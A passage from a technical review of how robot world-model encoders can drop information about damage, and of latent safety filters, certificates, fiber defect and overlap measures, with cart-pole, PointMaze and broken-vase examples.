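among the sets that exactly fill the embedding's capacity. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

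Suppose each recording lasts 200 steps and starts with an intact bowl, which cracks with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step. The crack then appears in about 1% of frames and carries 0.08 bits, of which all but about 0.0015 can be predicted from the previous frame. The crack is therefore almost perfectly persistent, but the layout of the room doesn't change at all during a recording. If the layout contains enough detail to fill the embedding, a set of features that describes only the layout scores very slightly higher than one that includes the crack. Levy and colleagues report a case of this kind from other researchers, in which a small fixed pattern took up most of the embedding and left little room for the scene.

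The slow-feature preference therefore keeps information about visible, lasting damage when the embedding has spare capacity, or when the other lasting features are the same in every recording. The second condition may hold for a robot trained only in its owner's kitchen, since a layout that never varies takes up no capacity, but it does not hold for one trained on footage from thousands of homes, where layouts differ.

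It does not help with the vase behind the wooden door. Even the one-second glimpse of the shards counts as slow only if the model predicts a fraction of a second ahead. If it predicts five seconds ahead, the shards are usually out of view by the moment it is predicting.

### Features that help to predict something else

A feature that is itself unpredictable can also survive if it helps to predict something else. Levy and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that changes at random. Its next colour is unpredictable, but its present colour helps to predict whether a cyclist will stop. They tested this by placing a two-valued light next to two pictures, one of which changed at each step. The better the light predicted which picture would change, the more accurately the embedding recorded the light, even though the light's own next value stayed random.

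Training to predict later frames would help a representation record some irreversible losses. Whether a bottle is empty determines what happens when the robot tilts it, so a visible fill level predicts later frames. But a crack in an ornament that nobody touches predicts only its own appearance in later frames.

Levy and colleagues also found that a feature can disappear from an embedding when another feature becomes more predictable, even if it hasn't itself changed. They trained encoders on two independent pairs of pictures, using an embedding too small for both. When they made one pair more predictable, the embedding recorded that pair better and the other worse. They infer that adding a sensor with highly predictable readings could push out existing features. An engineer who has checked that an encoder registers damage would therefore need to check again after adding a sensor and retraining.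 The tests used artificial images and an embedding of only three numbers, and the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

### Which objective must keep the difference

Whether training includes the agent's actions makes a large difference to what the encoder can drop. Rakelly and colleagues compare three objectives, each of which maximises mutual information between embeddings $Z$ and actions $A$:

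| Objective | Quantity to maximise | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Forward information | $I(Z_{t+1};\,Z_t,A_t)$ | Predict the next embedding from the present one and the action |
| State-only information | $I(Z_{t+k};\,Z_t)$ | Predict a later embedding without the action |
| Inverse information | $I(A_t;\,Z_{t+k}\mid Z_t)$ | Infer the action from two embeddings |

Maximising forward information is provably sufficient for control. If an encoder that does this merges two states, every action has the same best achievable value in both, under every reward that depends only on the state. This guarantee also helps with detecting losses. Suppose a reward gives one point for each step in which a vase is whole. A whole vase that can stay whole has a higher value under that reward than a permanently broken one, so an encoder that merged the two could not be maximising forward information, even if nobody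 ever used that reward.

State-only information has no such guarantee. In a counterexample with four states, two of the states lead to the same pair of next states, but with the effects of the two actions swapped. When the recorded actions are random, both states give the same forecast of the next state, so the encoder can merge them without lowering the objective. The best policy needs a different action in each, so planning on the merged states earns a return of 0.5, when the best possible is 1.0.

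Inverse information fails in another way. Taking the same action in two states can lead to different places, only one of which has the reward. If the encoder merges the two starting states, the destination still identifies the action the agent took, so the objective is at its maximum. The return is again 0.5 instead of 1.0. Also training the encoder to predict the immediate reward does not help if the merged states have the same immediate reward.

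Rakelly and colleagues then trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play in a simple video game where a paddle catches falling fruit. With inverse information, the embedding recorded the fruit's position poorly, since the fruit does not depend on the paddle's moves. Agents that used this embedding learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so its current position does not help predict its next one. With state-only information, a decoder could tell an open gripper from a closed one no better than chance. Forward information worked in both games.

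The proof for forward information rests on two assumptions that do not hold for a household robot. The first is that the encoder receives the full state, including the condition of a vase behind a door. The second is that the encoder maximizes forward information exactly. Falling short by 0.08 bits can be enough to lose the damage record. In their experiments, Rakelly and colleagues estimated forward information with a contrastive loss, which has the $\log N$ ceiling. This was adequate for a scene with a paddle and one piece of fruit. They warn that with a sufficiently complicated moving background, an encoder of limited size might represent the background and leave out the fruit.

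### A perfect loss with every unstable direction missing

A more recent proof shows how much a joint-embedding model can drop while it predicts the next embedding perfectly, actions included. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, study linear systems, in which the next state is

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Ba_t$$

for fixed matrices $A$ and $B$. Such a system has *modes*, directions in which an offset is multiplied by a fixed factor $\lambda$ at each step if nobody intervenes. The offset fades if $|\lambda|$ is below 1, stays the same size if it equals 1 and grows if it is above 1. An upright pole has a growing mode, because a slight lean soon becomes a fall.

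Let $F$ be the matrix that turns a state into an embedding, leaving aside a constant. Toso and colleagues prove that a controller using only embeddings can stabilize the system if and only if there is no nonzero direction $v$ with

$$Av=\lambda v,\qquad Fv=0,\qquad |\lambda|\ge 1$$

The embedding must capture every mode that does not fade by itself. Suppose it misses such a mode $v$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and take two starting states that differ by $v$. Their embeddings are equal, so the controller takes the same action in both. After $t$ steps the states differ by $\lambda^t v$, so their embeddings are still equal, the actions remain the same, and the difference never shrinks.

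Their second result is that training may not preserve these modes. They consider a standard recipe that combines the error in predicting the next embedding with SIGReg, a penalty that prevents collapse by pushing the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. Suppose the state divides into an unstable part and a stable part, and the unstable part does not affect the stable one. An encoder that keeps only the stable part can then predict its next embedding exactly. If the stable part has a Gaussian distribution, rescaling it also minimises SIGReg. This encoder therefore minimises the total loss, whatever the relative weights of the two terms, even though its embedding contains no information about the unstable modes.

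The proof shows that the objective permits this encoder, but not that training will produce it. In a small example, training came close enough to cause failure. The system had a growing mode, multiplied by 1.25 at each step, and a fading one, multiplied by 0.85, and the embedding was a single number. The recordings started with offsets of typical size 0.3 in the fading direction and 0.01 in the growing one. Toso and colleagues chose these sizes because a policy that avoids accidents rarely produces large unstable deviations. The learned direction was badly misaligned, and the resulting controller did not stabilize the system. Without correction, an unstable offset of 0.01 would grow to about 0.87 in 20 steps.

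### Recovering the actions

Toso and colleagues propose *endpoint inverse dynamics* as a remedy. They train an additional network to take the first and last embeddings of a window of $H$ steps and reconstruct all the actions in between. In their main version, this task replaces SIGReg.

They prove that if the reconstruction is exact and the recorded actions are varied enough, the encoder cannot drop any direction that actions can reach within $H$ steps. Exact reconstruction requires different action sequences from the same starting state to produce different final embeddings, and an encoder that dropped a reachable direction would give two such sequences the same embedding. They also show that unstable modes become more prominent as $H$ grows, because the effects of early actions multiply along them.

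Exact reconstruction requires the state and the embedding to each have at least as many dimensions as there are action values in the window. With six action values per step, a three-step window already requires 18 dimensions. In practice, Toso and colleagues use the reconstruction error as one term in the loss and do not require it to reach zero.

The method was tested on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), walking on two legs (Walker2D) and steering a point through a U-shaped maze (PointMaze). The linear controller in the table relies on an accurate model of small deviations near the goal. The sampling planner tries many action sequences in the learned model and replans as it goes. Each result is based on ten trials.

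| Task and measure | Prediction with SIGReg | Prediction with endpoint inverse dynamics | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, linear controller | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CartPole, sampling planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Walker2D, distance covered | 0.06 m | 9.15 m | 14.43 m |
| PointMaze, linear controller | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| PointMaze, sampling planner | 90% | 90% | 100% |

In CartPole, the linear controller failed to balance the pole with the SIGReg model, even though the encoder received the cart's exact physical state along with the images. The sampling planner succeeded with the same model, so the embedding must have retained some information about the pole's lean in a form that the linear controller could not use. This loss is less complete than the one in the proof. The remedy made less difference in PointMaze, which has no unstable modes.

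Toso and colleagues also applied their method to other researchers' pretrained encoders, which they kept fixed while training a small network on top. The linear controller succeeded in every trial with the iBOT encoder under one version of the training, but failed with DINOv2 under every version. They conclude that the method cannot recover what a fixed encoder has discarded. That is true in general, but judging by their measurements, DINOv2 seems to have had an additional problem. Its output changed 22 to 26 times as much as the physical state did, while iBOT's changed by about the same amount as the state. Small movements were present in DINOv2's output, but they were so exaggerated that the predictor had trouble modelling them.

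### What the actions do not reveal

The guarantee covers directions that the agent's actions can reach, but this doesn't include everything the agent could break. Suppose the state consists of the angle of a robot's wrist and the amount of rice in the bottle the robot holds. An action $a$ adds $a$ to the angle and removes $a$ from the rice. If an encoder keeps only the angle, the current embedding and the action predict the next embedding perfectly, and the change in angle reveals the action exactly. The encoder also satisfies the theorem for a one-step window, because the only reachable direction changes both numbers and the embedding changes with the angle. But at any given angle, the embedding is the same for a full bottle and an empty one.

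No action in this system can change the amount of rice without also changing the angle, so the robot can't refill an empty bottle and keep its wrist where it is. Toso and colleagues exclude such systems by assuming that actions can correct every mode that does not fade by itself, whereas an irrecoverable loss is a change that actions cannot correct. Linear systems also describe one-way events poorly. In the example, tilting the bottle back would put the rice back in.

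The same redundancy can arise with the vase. When the arm knocks it over, the arm's positions before and after are enough to infer the movement, so also recording the shards would not improve the inference. Similarly, recording a crack does not help match two pictures when the layout already identifies the kitchen.

Action reconstruction is even less likely to preserve information about things the agent does not affect. In the three-dot test by Sobal and colleagues, inverse dynamics located the dot that the agent moved, but did hardly better on the stationary dot than always guessing the centre. A bowl that cracked before the robot arrived, or that someone else dropped, is like the stationary dot because the robot's actions did not cause the damage.

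Toso and colleagues keep the prediction term in their loss, which might preserve some of what action reconstruction omits. Levy and colleagues expect that giving the predictor the agent's actions will favour features the agent affects, which would help with damage the agent causes. They tested this with a picture standing in for the action, and the picture that this stand-in influenced became easier to recover in most settings. They have not yet tested it with real actions.

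## When no check on the embedding can detect a loss

Checking each action before the robot takes it is one way to guard against the effects of information that training dropped from the embedding. But a check that receives only the embedding and the proposed action lacks that information too. Recent proofs establish when such a check can still guarantee safety and when no such check can.

### A filter between the policy and the motors

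A *latent safety filter* takes the embedding and a proposed action, and replaces the action if it looks unsafe. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy developed the method for failures that are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to write as an equation, such as sweets spilling from an open bag (*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, 2025).

They begin with a world model trained on a robot's camera images and actions. A classifier $\ell$ then learns from labelled images to give embeddings of failures a negative score and all others a positive one. By the time a spill is visible, however, it is too late to prevent it, so another network learns a value

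$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the embedding that the world model predicts after action $a$. $V$ is the lowest score the robot would get from now on if it acted as safely as it could. A negative value means that, according to the world model, failure is unavoidable. Before each action, the filter predicts the next embedding and allows the action only if $V$ there is above a small threshold. Otherwise it substitutes the safest action it has learned.

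In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others. In one unsafe run, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, after the neighbouring blocks had fallen, but $V$ was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. With the filter, a block fell in 20% of runs, down from 36% without it. In a test with a real arm and an open bag of Skittles, the filter reduced spills by 63.6% for a policy trained on risky demonstrations, based on 15 runs with the filter and 15 without. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the method to walking robots, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works towards filters that depend on language.

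Nakamura and colleagues point out that the robot can only try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". Since $\ell$ and $V$ depend only on the embedding, each has a single value for the whole fiber.

### Carrying a guarantee from the embedding to the world

Whether a guarantee holds for the physical system depends on the full state, written $x$ here. Let $h(x)$ measure true safety, with negative values for unsafe states, and let $E(x)$ now stand for the sensors and encoder together. A *certificate* is a function $\phi$ of the embedding that never exceeds true safety:

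$$\phi(E(x)) \le h(x)\quad\text{for every reachable state } x$$

If $\phi$ is zero or more, the physical system is safe.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out how a guarantee can survive errors in the world model. They use a *barrier function* $\phi$, which can decrease at a rate of at most $\alpha\phi$. As $\phi$ approaches zero, so does the permitted rate, so $\phi$ never becomes negative if the world model is exact. If the model's prediction of how fast the embedding moves is instead wrong by at most $\gamma$, and $\phi$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between embeddings, then $\phi$ can fall to $-L\gamma/\alpha$ but no lower. With $L = 1$, $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 4$, the designer needs a safety margin of 0.1.

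This margin covers errors in the model but not merged states. For those, Lutkus and colleagues count an embedding as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. If a broken vase counts as unsafe, this rule excludes the closed-door embedding, and with it every state in which the vase behind the door is whole. They acknowledge in a footnote that the rule can exclude safe states. The rule is sound, but it does not measure how much safety varies among the merged states, and it may leave no safe embeddings.

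### A constant reading while safety runs out

Kim and colleagues, who ran the wax experiment, ended by asking when a learned representation is sufficient for reliable control. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues answer a version of that question for safety. Their main example has two variables:

$$\dot x_1 = c\,x_2 + u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \dot x_2 = -a\,x_2 + b\,x_1$$

A dot means rate of change, and $u$ is the action. The encoder keeps only the first variable, so $z = x_1$ and $x_2$ is hidden. The constant $c$ determines how strongly the hidden variable affects the visible one. When left alone, the hidden variable fades if $a$ is positive and grows if $a$ is negative. True safety is $h = 1 - x_1 - \ell x_2$, where $\ell$ is now a positive constant that sets how much the hidden variable affects safety.

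Suppose that $c = 0$, $a = -0.1$ and $\ell = 1$, and that the policy always chooses $u = 0$. Two runs start with $x_1 = 0$. In the safe run the hidden variable starts at exactly 0 and stays there, so safety is always 1. In the unsafe run it starts at 0.01 and grows, so after $t$ seconds

$$h = 1 - 0.01\,e^{0.1t}$$

This reaches zero when $e^{0.1t} = 100$, at about 46 seconds.

| Time (seconds) | Embedding, both runs | Model error, both runs | True safety, safe run | True safety, unsafe run |
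|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 46 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.48 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3.03 |

The model error is zero because the world model only has to predict the embedding, and its equation, $\dot z = u$, does so exactly. The function $1 - z$ is a valid barrier for this model and equals 1 throughout both runs. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Lutkus and colleagues, which does not apply here because every fiber contains an unsafe state and their rule therefore leaves no safe embeddings. But an engineer who measured only the model error would find nothing wrong.

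### Three conditions that rule out every certificate

No other function of the embedding would work either. A certificate has only one value at $z = 0$, and that value would have to be at or below true safety throughout the unsafe run. No number is low enough, because true safety falls without limit during that run.

Mootz and colleagues identify three conditions that together make a certificate impossible in this system:

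- The hidden direction is unobservable from the embedding, so it never affects the embedding, even later.
- It is unstable, so a small difference grows.
- True safety has no lower limit along the reachable part of the fiber.

Without instability, the hidden variable and the harm stay within limits as long as the visible variable does. If the hidden variable affects the embedding ($c \neq 0$), a monitor can recover it from the embedding's motion as $x_2 = (\dot z - u)/c$. This works poorly when $c$ is small, because dividing by $c$ magnifies measurement errors. With $c = 0.01$, an error of 0.001 in $\dot z$ becomes an error of 0.1 in $x_2$, which is ten times the starting value of $x_2$ in the unsafe run.

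The third condition fails if the harm levels off. Mootz and colleagues replace $x_2$ in the safety function with $\tanh(x_2)$, which never exceeds 1. If $\ell = 0.5$, the hidden variable can then lower safety by at most 0.5. The function $\phi(z) = 0.5 - z$ allows for this maximum loss, so it is a certificate even though the hidden variable still grows undetected.

A corollary rules out detection as well as certification. The two runs have the same embeddings and actions at every moment, so no function of past embeddings and actions can distinguish them. A larger network can't distinguish them either, nor can a network with a perfect memory of past embeddings or any measure of the model's error.

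Some current filters rely on such a measure. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) compare each predicted embedding with the one inferred from the next observation, and make the filter more cautious as the gap grows. They tested this on a simulated car that sped up by 50% on a slippery patch. The gap widened on the patch, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. Disagreement among several predictors, which another filter relies on instead, stayed low. In the two-variable system, the gap would stay at zero, so by the corollary this filter would be no more cautious in the unsafe run than in the safe one.

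The corollary does not cover a monitor that receives the camera image directly, which can still detect a difference that only the encoder dropped. The corollary also assumes a fixed policy. In a linear system, changing the policy would not help, because if one sequence of actions fails to separate two states, every sequence fails. A kitchen is not linear in this sense, since opening the cupboard would reveal the broken vase.

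The same limit applies to a single yes-or-no decision. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues show that if an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another with the same embedding, any filter that relies only on that embedding is wrong in at least one of the two states. They use labelled data to estimate how many safe actions a filter must refuse as a result, and call this the *overlap*.

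### How far safety can vary along a fiber

When a certificate is possible, its usefulness depends on how much safety varies between states that share an embedding. Mootz and colleagues measure this with the *fiber defect*. For each embedding $z$, they choose a reference state $x_z$ on its fiber and compute

$$D(z) = \sup_{x}\,\big[h(x_z) - h(x)\big]$$

over the reachable states $x$ on that fiber. This is the furthest that true safety can fall below the reference state's value while the embedding stays the same. States safer than the reference do not add to the defect.

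Their main theorem combines this with the margin for model error. It requires a barrier function that is no higher than true safety at each reference state, and a finite largest defect $\bar D$ over all reachable fibers. If $\phi$ starts at or above $-L\gamma/\alpha$, then at all later times

$$h(x(t)) \;\ge\; \phi(z(t)) - D(z(t)) \;\ge\; -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar D\Big)$$

The final bound is negative, so by itself it only limits how unsafe the system can become. To guarantee safety, the designer has to build both margins into the barrier the filter enforces, then check that the barrier condition still holds. A more accurate world model reduces $L\gamma/\alpha$ but leaves $\bar D$ unchanged.

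In another version of the two-variable system, the defect grows as the hidden variable becomes less stable. Mootz and colleagues set $b = 1$, $c = 0$, $\ell = 0.5$ and $u = 0$, keep the visible variable at 0.5, and start the hidden variable between −0.5 and 0.8. If $a$ is positive, the hidden variable settles towards $0.5/a$. In the reference state, the hidden variable is 0.

| Stability $a$ | Upper limit of hidden variable | Fiber defect | Barrier value | Worst true safety |
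|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | None | Infinite | 0.5 | No lower limit |

The barrier value is 0.5 in every row. At $a = 0.25$, the hidden variable is stable and the defect is finite, but the system can still become unsafe. Stability guarantees that some margin is large enough, but that margin may be larger than the designer can accept.

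In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a related method that checks a certificate's worst case over every state consistent with a robot's measurement errors. In a simulated task, a quadrotor carrying a hanging load got through a gate without a collision in five of five attempts, compared with one of five when the check used only the best estimate of the state. These results are empirical, because the margins computed for the trained model were too poor for a formal guarantee to carry over to the physical system. Better sensors would shrink the set of possible states, but Mootz and colleagues note that more precise measurements do not shrink the fiber, because the encoder determines it.

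### Which dropped information is harmless

In control theory, a linear system is *detectable* if every mode that never shows up in the measurements fades without intervention. Toso and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary for stabilizing a system from its embedding. *Reconstructing Indistinguishable Solutions Via Set-Valued KKL Observer* (2023) explains that an estimator cannot distinguish two histories that produce the same measurements, so its estimate will reliably approach the truth only if those histories approach each other.

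Guaranteeing safety requires a weaker condition than detectability. Mootz and colleagues call a safety function *safety-detectable* if it does not depend on any hidden mode that grows. The encoder may therefore drop a growing mode that does not affect safety.

For linear systems, this gives an exact criterion under some conditions. The safety function must also be linear up to a constant, the visible part of the state and the set of starting states must be bounded, and no hidden mode may lie exactly on the border between fading and growing. If safety is then detectable, every barrier that meets the theorem's other conditions carries over to the physical system with a finite margin. If safety is not detectable, no continuous certificate exists, provided the possible starting states surround at least one whose true safety stays below some limit.

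The proof of the negative half takes a run from that starting state and shifts the start slightly along a hidden, growing mode, once in each direction. All three runs have the same embeddings and therefore the same actions, so the shifts grow. Because the safety function is linear, the two shifts change safety by equal and opposite amounts. At any moment, one shifted run is therefore less safe than the original by that amount, which has no limit. A certificate would have to be at least as low as that run's safety, which is impossible because a continuous function on a bounded set of embeddings has a lowest value.

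The test for safety-detectability needs only the system's equations, the encoder and the safety function, so an engineer could apply it before training a policy or a filter. But nobody has the equations for a robot that learns from images, so the engineer would have to estimate the defect from data.

### Sixty encoders for a pole on a cart

Mootz and colleagues simulated a cart that balances a pole. The system is safe as long as the cart stays on a track that extends 2 metres either side of the centre. They first used an encoder that kept only the pole's angle and angular speed. Two runs began with the pole at the same lean, but one cart started at rest in the centre, while the other started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The embeddings and model errors were identical in both runs throughout, yet the carts left the track at opposite ends, the first after 9.0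 seconds and the second after 1.8.

The researchers then trained 60 encoders to compress the four numbers that describe the cart and pole into two. Thirty plain encoders learned to predict how their embeddings would change and to imitate an expert controller. The other thirty had an extra term in the training loss that rewarded keeping the cart's position recoverable from the embedding. Both groups imitated the expert equally well. One plain encoder let the cart leave the track, so the researchers excluded it from the comparison of bounds.

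| Measure | Plain encoders | Encoders with the position term |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in recovering the cart's position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Average model error (range) | 0.96 (0.23 to 2.27) | 1.29 (0.38 to 3.49) |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a useful bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound counts as useful here if some cart positions still qualify as safe after both margins are subtracted. True safety ranges from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at the edge, so a defect of 0.803 is about 80% of that range.

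The estimated fiber defect completely separated the encoders with a useful bound from those without one. Their ranges of model error overlapped, and the average error was higher for the encoders with a useful bound. Anyone who chose an encoder for its low model error could easily have picked one without a useful bound.

The test measured what the theorem could guarantee, not how safely the systems behaved, since the 29 plain encoders also kept the cart on the track. The excluded encoder shows the danger more directly, because in one run the cart reached the edge of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26. The number of encoders with useful bounds also depends on the barrier's rate $\alpha$, a design choice. With the position term, 3 of 30 encoders had useful bounds at $\alpha = 1$ and all 30 did at $\alpha = 8$, while none of the plain encoders did at any rate tested.

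These encoders received the physical state instead of images. The researchers estimated the defect from sampled states, so the estimates may be too high or too low. The improvement also required someone to know in advance that the cart's position mattered. Similarly, someone would have to specify that a vase matters before a household robot breaks it.

### Broken vases and hidden leaks

The systems in these proofs change smoothly, and Mootz and colleagues did not test irrecoverable losses, so what follows is an inference from their results.

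A single broken vase is a bounded loss. Suppose true safety is 1 while the vase is whole and 0.7 once it is broken. With the whole vase as the reference state, the closed-door embedding has a fiber defect of 0.3, so a certificate can exist. But its value there can be at most 0.7, so every state on the fiber is treated as if the vase were broken. The robot can still work with this margin, but the certificate does not protect the vase, because its value stays the same if the robot breaks the vase out of view.

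If breaking the vase is the failure to prevent, true safety is negative once it breaks, and any certificate for the closed-door embedding is negative too. A filter that enforced this certificate would treat every closed cupboard as unsafe. Several smaller losses can have the same effect. For example, if breaking each of four vases lowers safety by 0.3, the worst case falls from 1 to −0.2.

The designer can avoid this by making the loss unreachable, since the defect counts only reachable states. If a mechanical stop keeps the arm from touching the back shelf, and nothing else can break the vase, the broken state no longer counts. The protection then comes from the hardware, not the embedding.

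There may be no certificate for a hidden leak that keeps growing. If the robot cracks a water pipe behind a wall and the flow widens the crack, the damage resembles the growing variable in the unsafe run for as long as it stays hidden. The impossibility result would apply if the damage never affected the embedding and had no upper limit. Real leaks usually break one of these conditions eventually. A damp patch may appear on the wall, or the tank may run dry, which limits the loss, though the limit may still be far too large for a useful margin.

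Regular inspection can also limit the loss. In the two-variable example, suppose someone checks the pipe every 30 seconds and reduces any hidden damage to 0.01 or less. The damage then never exceeds about 0.20, so a certificate of 0.80 is possible at $z = 0$. With 60 seconds between inspections, the damage could reach about 4.03, and true safety could fall to −3.03 before the next inspection.

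## Experiments in simulation and on robots

Proofs about two-variable systems show that an embedding can hide a danger completely, but they don't show how often trained world models do this or what the consequences are. Two studies measured the effect with camera images, one for each kind of aliasing. In a simulated maze, the camera recorded an obstacle, but the encoder left it out of the embedding. In two robot-arm tasks, the temperature of a pan of wax and the contents of an opaque bottle mattered, but the camera did not directly record them.

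### A block in the maze

In their November 2026 study, Mootz and colleagues used PointMaze, the U-shaped maze in which Toso and colleagues had steered a simulated ball to a goal. They added a block that fills one randomly chosen cell in each episode. The encoder receives two successive camera images of 64 by 64 pixels and the ball's position and velocity. The walls never move, so the ball's position is enough to avoid them, but only the images show where the block is. Many robots can similarly measure their own position and speed but depend on a camera to detect obstacles.

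Each action consists of five pushes on the ball. A latent safety filter checks each action beforehand and makes the ball brake if the action looks unsafe. Any contact with a wall or the block, whether during the five pushes or in the braking that follows them, makes the action a hazard. The researchers recorded 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of the actions were hazards.

### Counting the safe actions a filter has to refuse

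The fiber defect, which measures how far safety can fall among states that share an embedding, is not much help with yes-or-no labels. It reaches its highest possible value as soon as one safe and one unsafe state share an embedding, so it cannot rank encoders. Embeddings are also continuous, so two recorded images hardly ever produce exactly the same one, and the fiber defect would not count two nearly identical embeddings with opposite labels.

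Mootz and colleagues therefore sort the recorded steps into *cells*, groups with similar embeddings and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains at least one hazard. An invented example with 100 safe steps and 20 hazards shows how it works:

| Cell | Safe steps | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a filter gives one decision per cell and must accept none of the 20 hazards. It then has to refuse cells B, C and D, and with them 50 of the 100 safe steps. The overlap is 0.5. No filter of this type can refuse fewer safe steps, because accepting any of the three cells would let a hazard through. In general, if cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe steps and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is

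$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

and the same argument proves that it is the smallest share of safe steps such a filter can refuse without accepting a recorded hazard.

Cell B shows how strict this standard is, since one hazard rules out 30 safe steps. A filter in actual use would be less crude, because its classifier receives the embedding itself and can draw a boundary through a cell. The overlap also depends on cell size, since larger cells mix more steps together. The overlap is best suited to comparing encoders at the same cell size, and it does not predict how many actions a trained filter will refuse.

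### Three places to add safety labels

A world model can learn to predict without information about what is dangerous, but a filter needs examples labelled safe or unsafe. Existing designs differ in which part learns from those labels.

Some methods build a classifier on top of a pretrained world model. *AnySafe* (2025) presents a filter of this kind that lets the user specify what to avoid by supplying an image while the robot is running. The filter depends on the encoder. If images with and without shards have the same embedding, supplying a picture of shards would mark the undamaged scene as a failure too.

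Other designs add the labels to the world model's own training, which trains the encoder to keep the information the labels depend on. Mootz and colleagues cite *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) as an example. Its filter also treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. In a simulated task where an arm pulls the middle block from a stack, doing so reduced failures from 30% to 20%. This helps with situations missing from the training data, which is a separate problem from the embedding leaving out details.

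Another approach is to leave the world model unchanged and train a separate encoder for the filter. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a representation of this kind, learned from the agent's past experience under many different policies. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), Tabbara, Yang and colleagues started with encoders pretrained on large image collections and retrained them together with the filter. Across three simulated tasks, retraining increased violations for only two of 18 filters. With one version of the DINOv2 encoder, retraining reduced violations from 5.0 to 0.6 per episode for a car steering around two obstacles, and the car still reached its goal 98% of the time. In a harder driving task, violations fell from 49 to 31, but the car reached its goal in only 26% of episodes instead of 44%. With no filter,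 it always reached the goal but had 61 violations.

Mootz and colleagues built all three designs for the maze. The planner's embedding and the jointly trained embedding each have 192 numbers. The separate safety encoder produces only 20, four of which are the ball's position and velocity. If those 20 numbers preserve information about the block and the larger embeddings don't, lack of space can't explain the loss.

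### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Each filter gives an action a danger score and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. *Conformal calibration* sets this threshold using hazards kept out of training. For the maze, the researchers ranked 598 such hazards by score and set the threshold at the eleventh lowest. A new hazard of the same kind is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 11 in 599, or about 1.8%. This keeps the share of hazards that the filter accepts within the chosen limit of 2%.

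The calculation works even if the score is poor. With a poor embedding, many hazards look harmless, so the threshold has to be low, and the filter also refuses many safe actions. All three designs therefore have the same limit on misses and can be compared by how many actions they refuse.

| Measure | Planner's embedding | Jointly trained embedding | Separate safety embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
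| Hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Goals reached | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The separate safety encoder had less than half the overlap of the other two, and its filter refused about half as many safe actions. These overlaps are for 100 groups of embeddings, each divided further by action. All the overlaps were higher with 50 groups and lower with 200, but the safety encoder's was the lowest each time. Its advantage in refusals was largest when the limit on misses was strict, as it would need to be to prevent permanent losses. At a limit of 0.2%, its filter refused 28% of safe actions, while the other two refused about 65%. At a limit of 20%, all three refused about 4%.

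Adding safety labels to the world model's own training lowered the overlap by only about a hundredth and slightly increased the refusals.

The third row of the table shows a weakness of calibration. The filter on the planner's embedding accepted 1.8% of hazards overall but 15.3% of those due to the block. The limit applies to all hazards together, so a filter can meet it while accepting a large share of one kind. If broken vases made up one hazard in 50, a filter could accept all of them and still meet a 2% limit.

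Even with the full state, including the block's position, the same type of classifier refused 26% of safe actions, more than with the safety embedding. This is presumably because the safety encoder had already arranged the information in a form that a small classifier could use. The comparison covers only the classifiers the researchers trained, which may not be the best possible ones.

### Two scenes that differ only in the block

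Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes to check whether each embedding kept information about the block. The scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity, goal and action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates the pair if it rejects the hazardous action and accepts the safe one.

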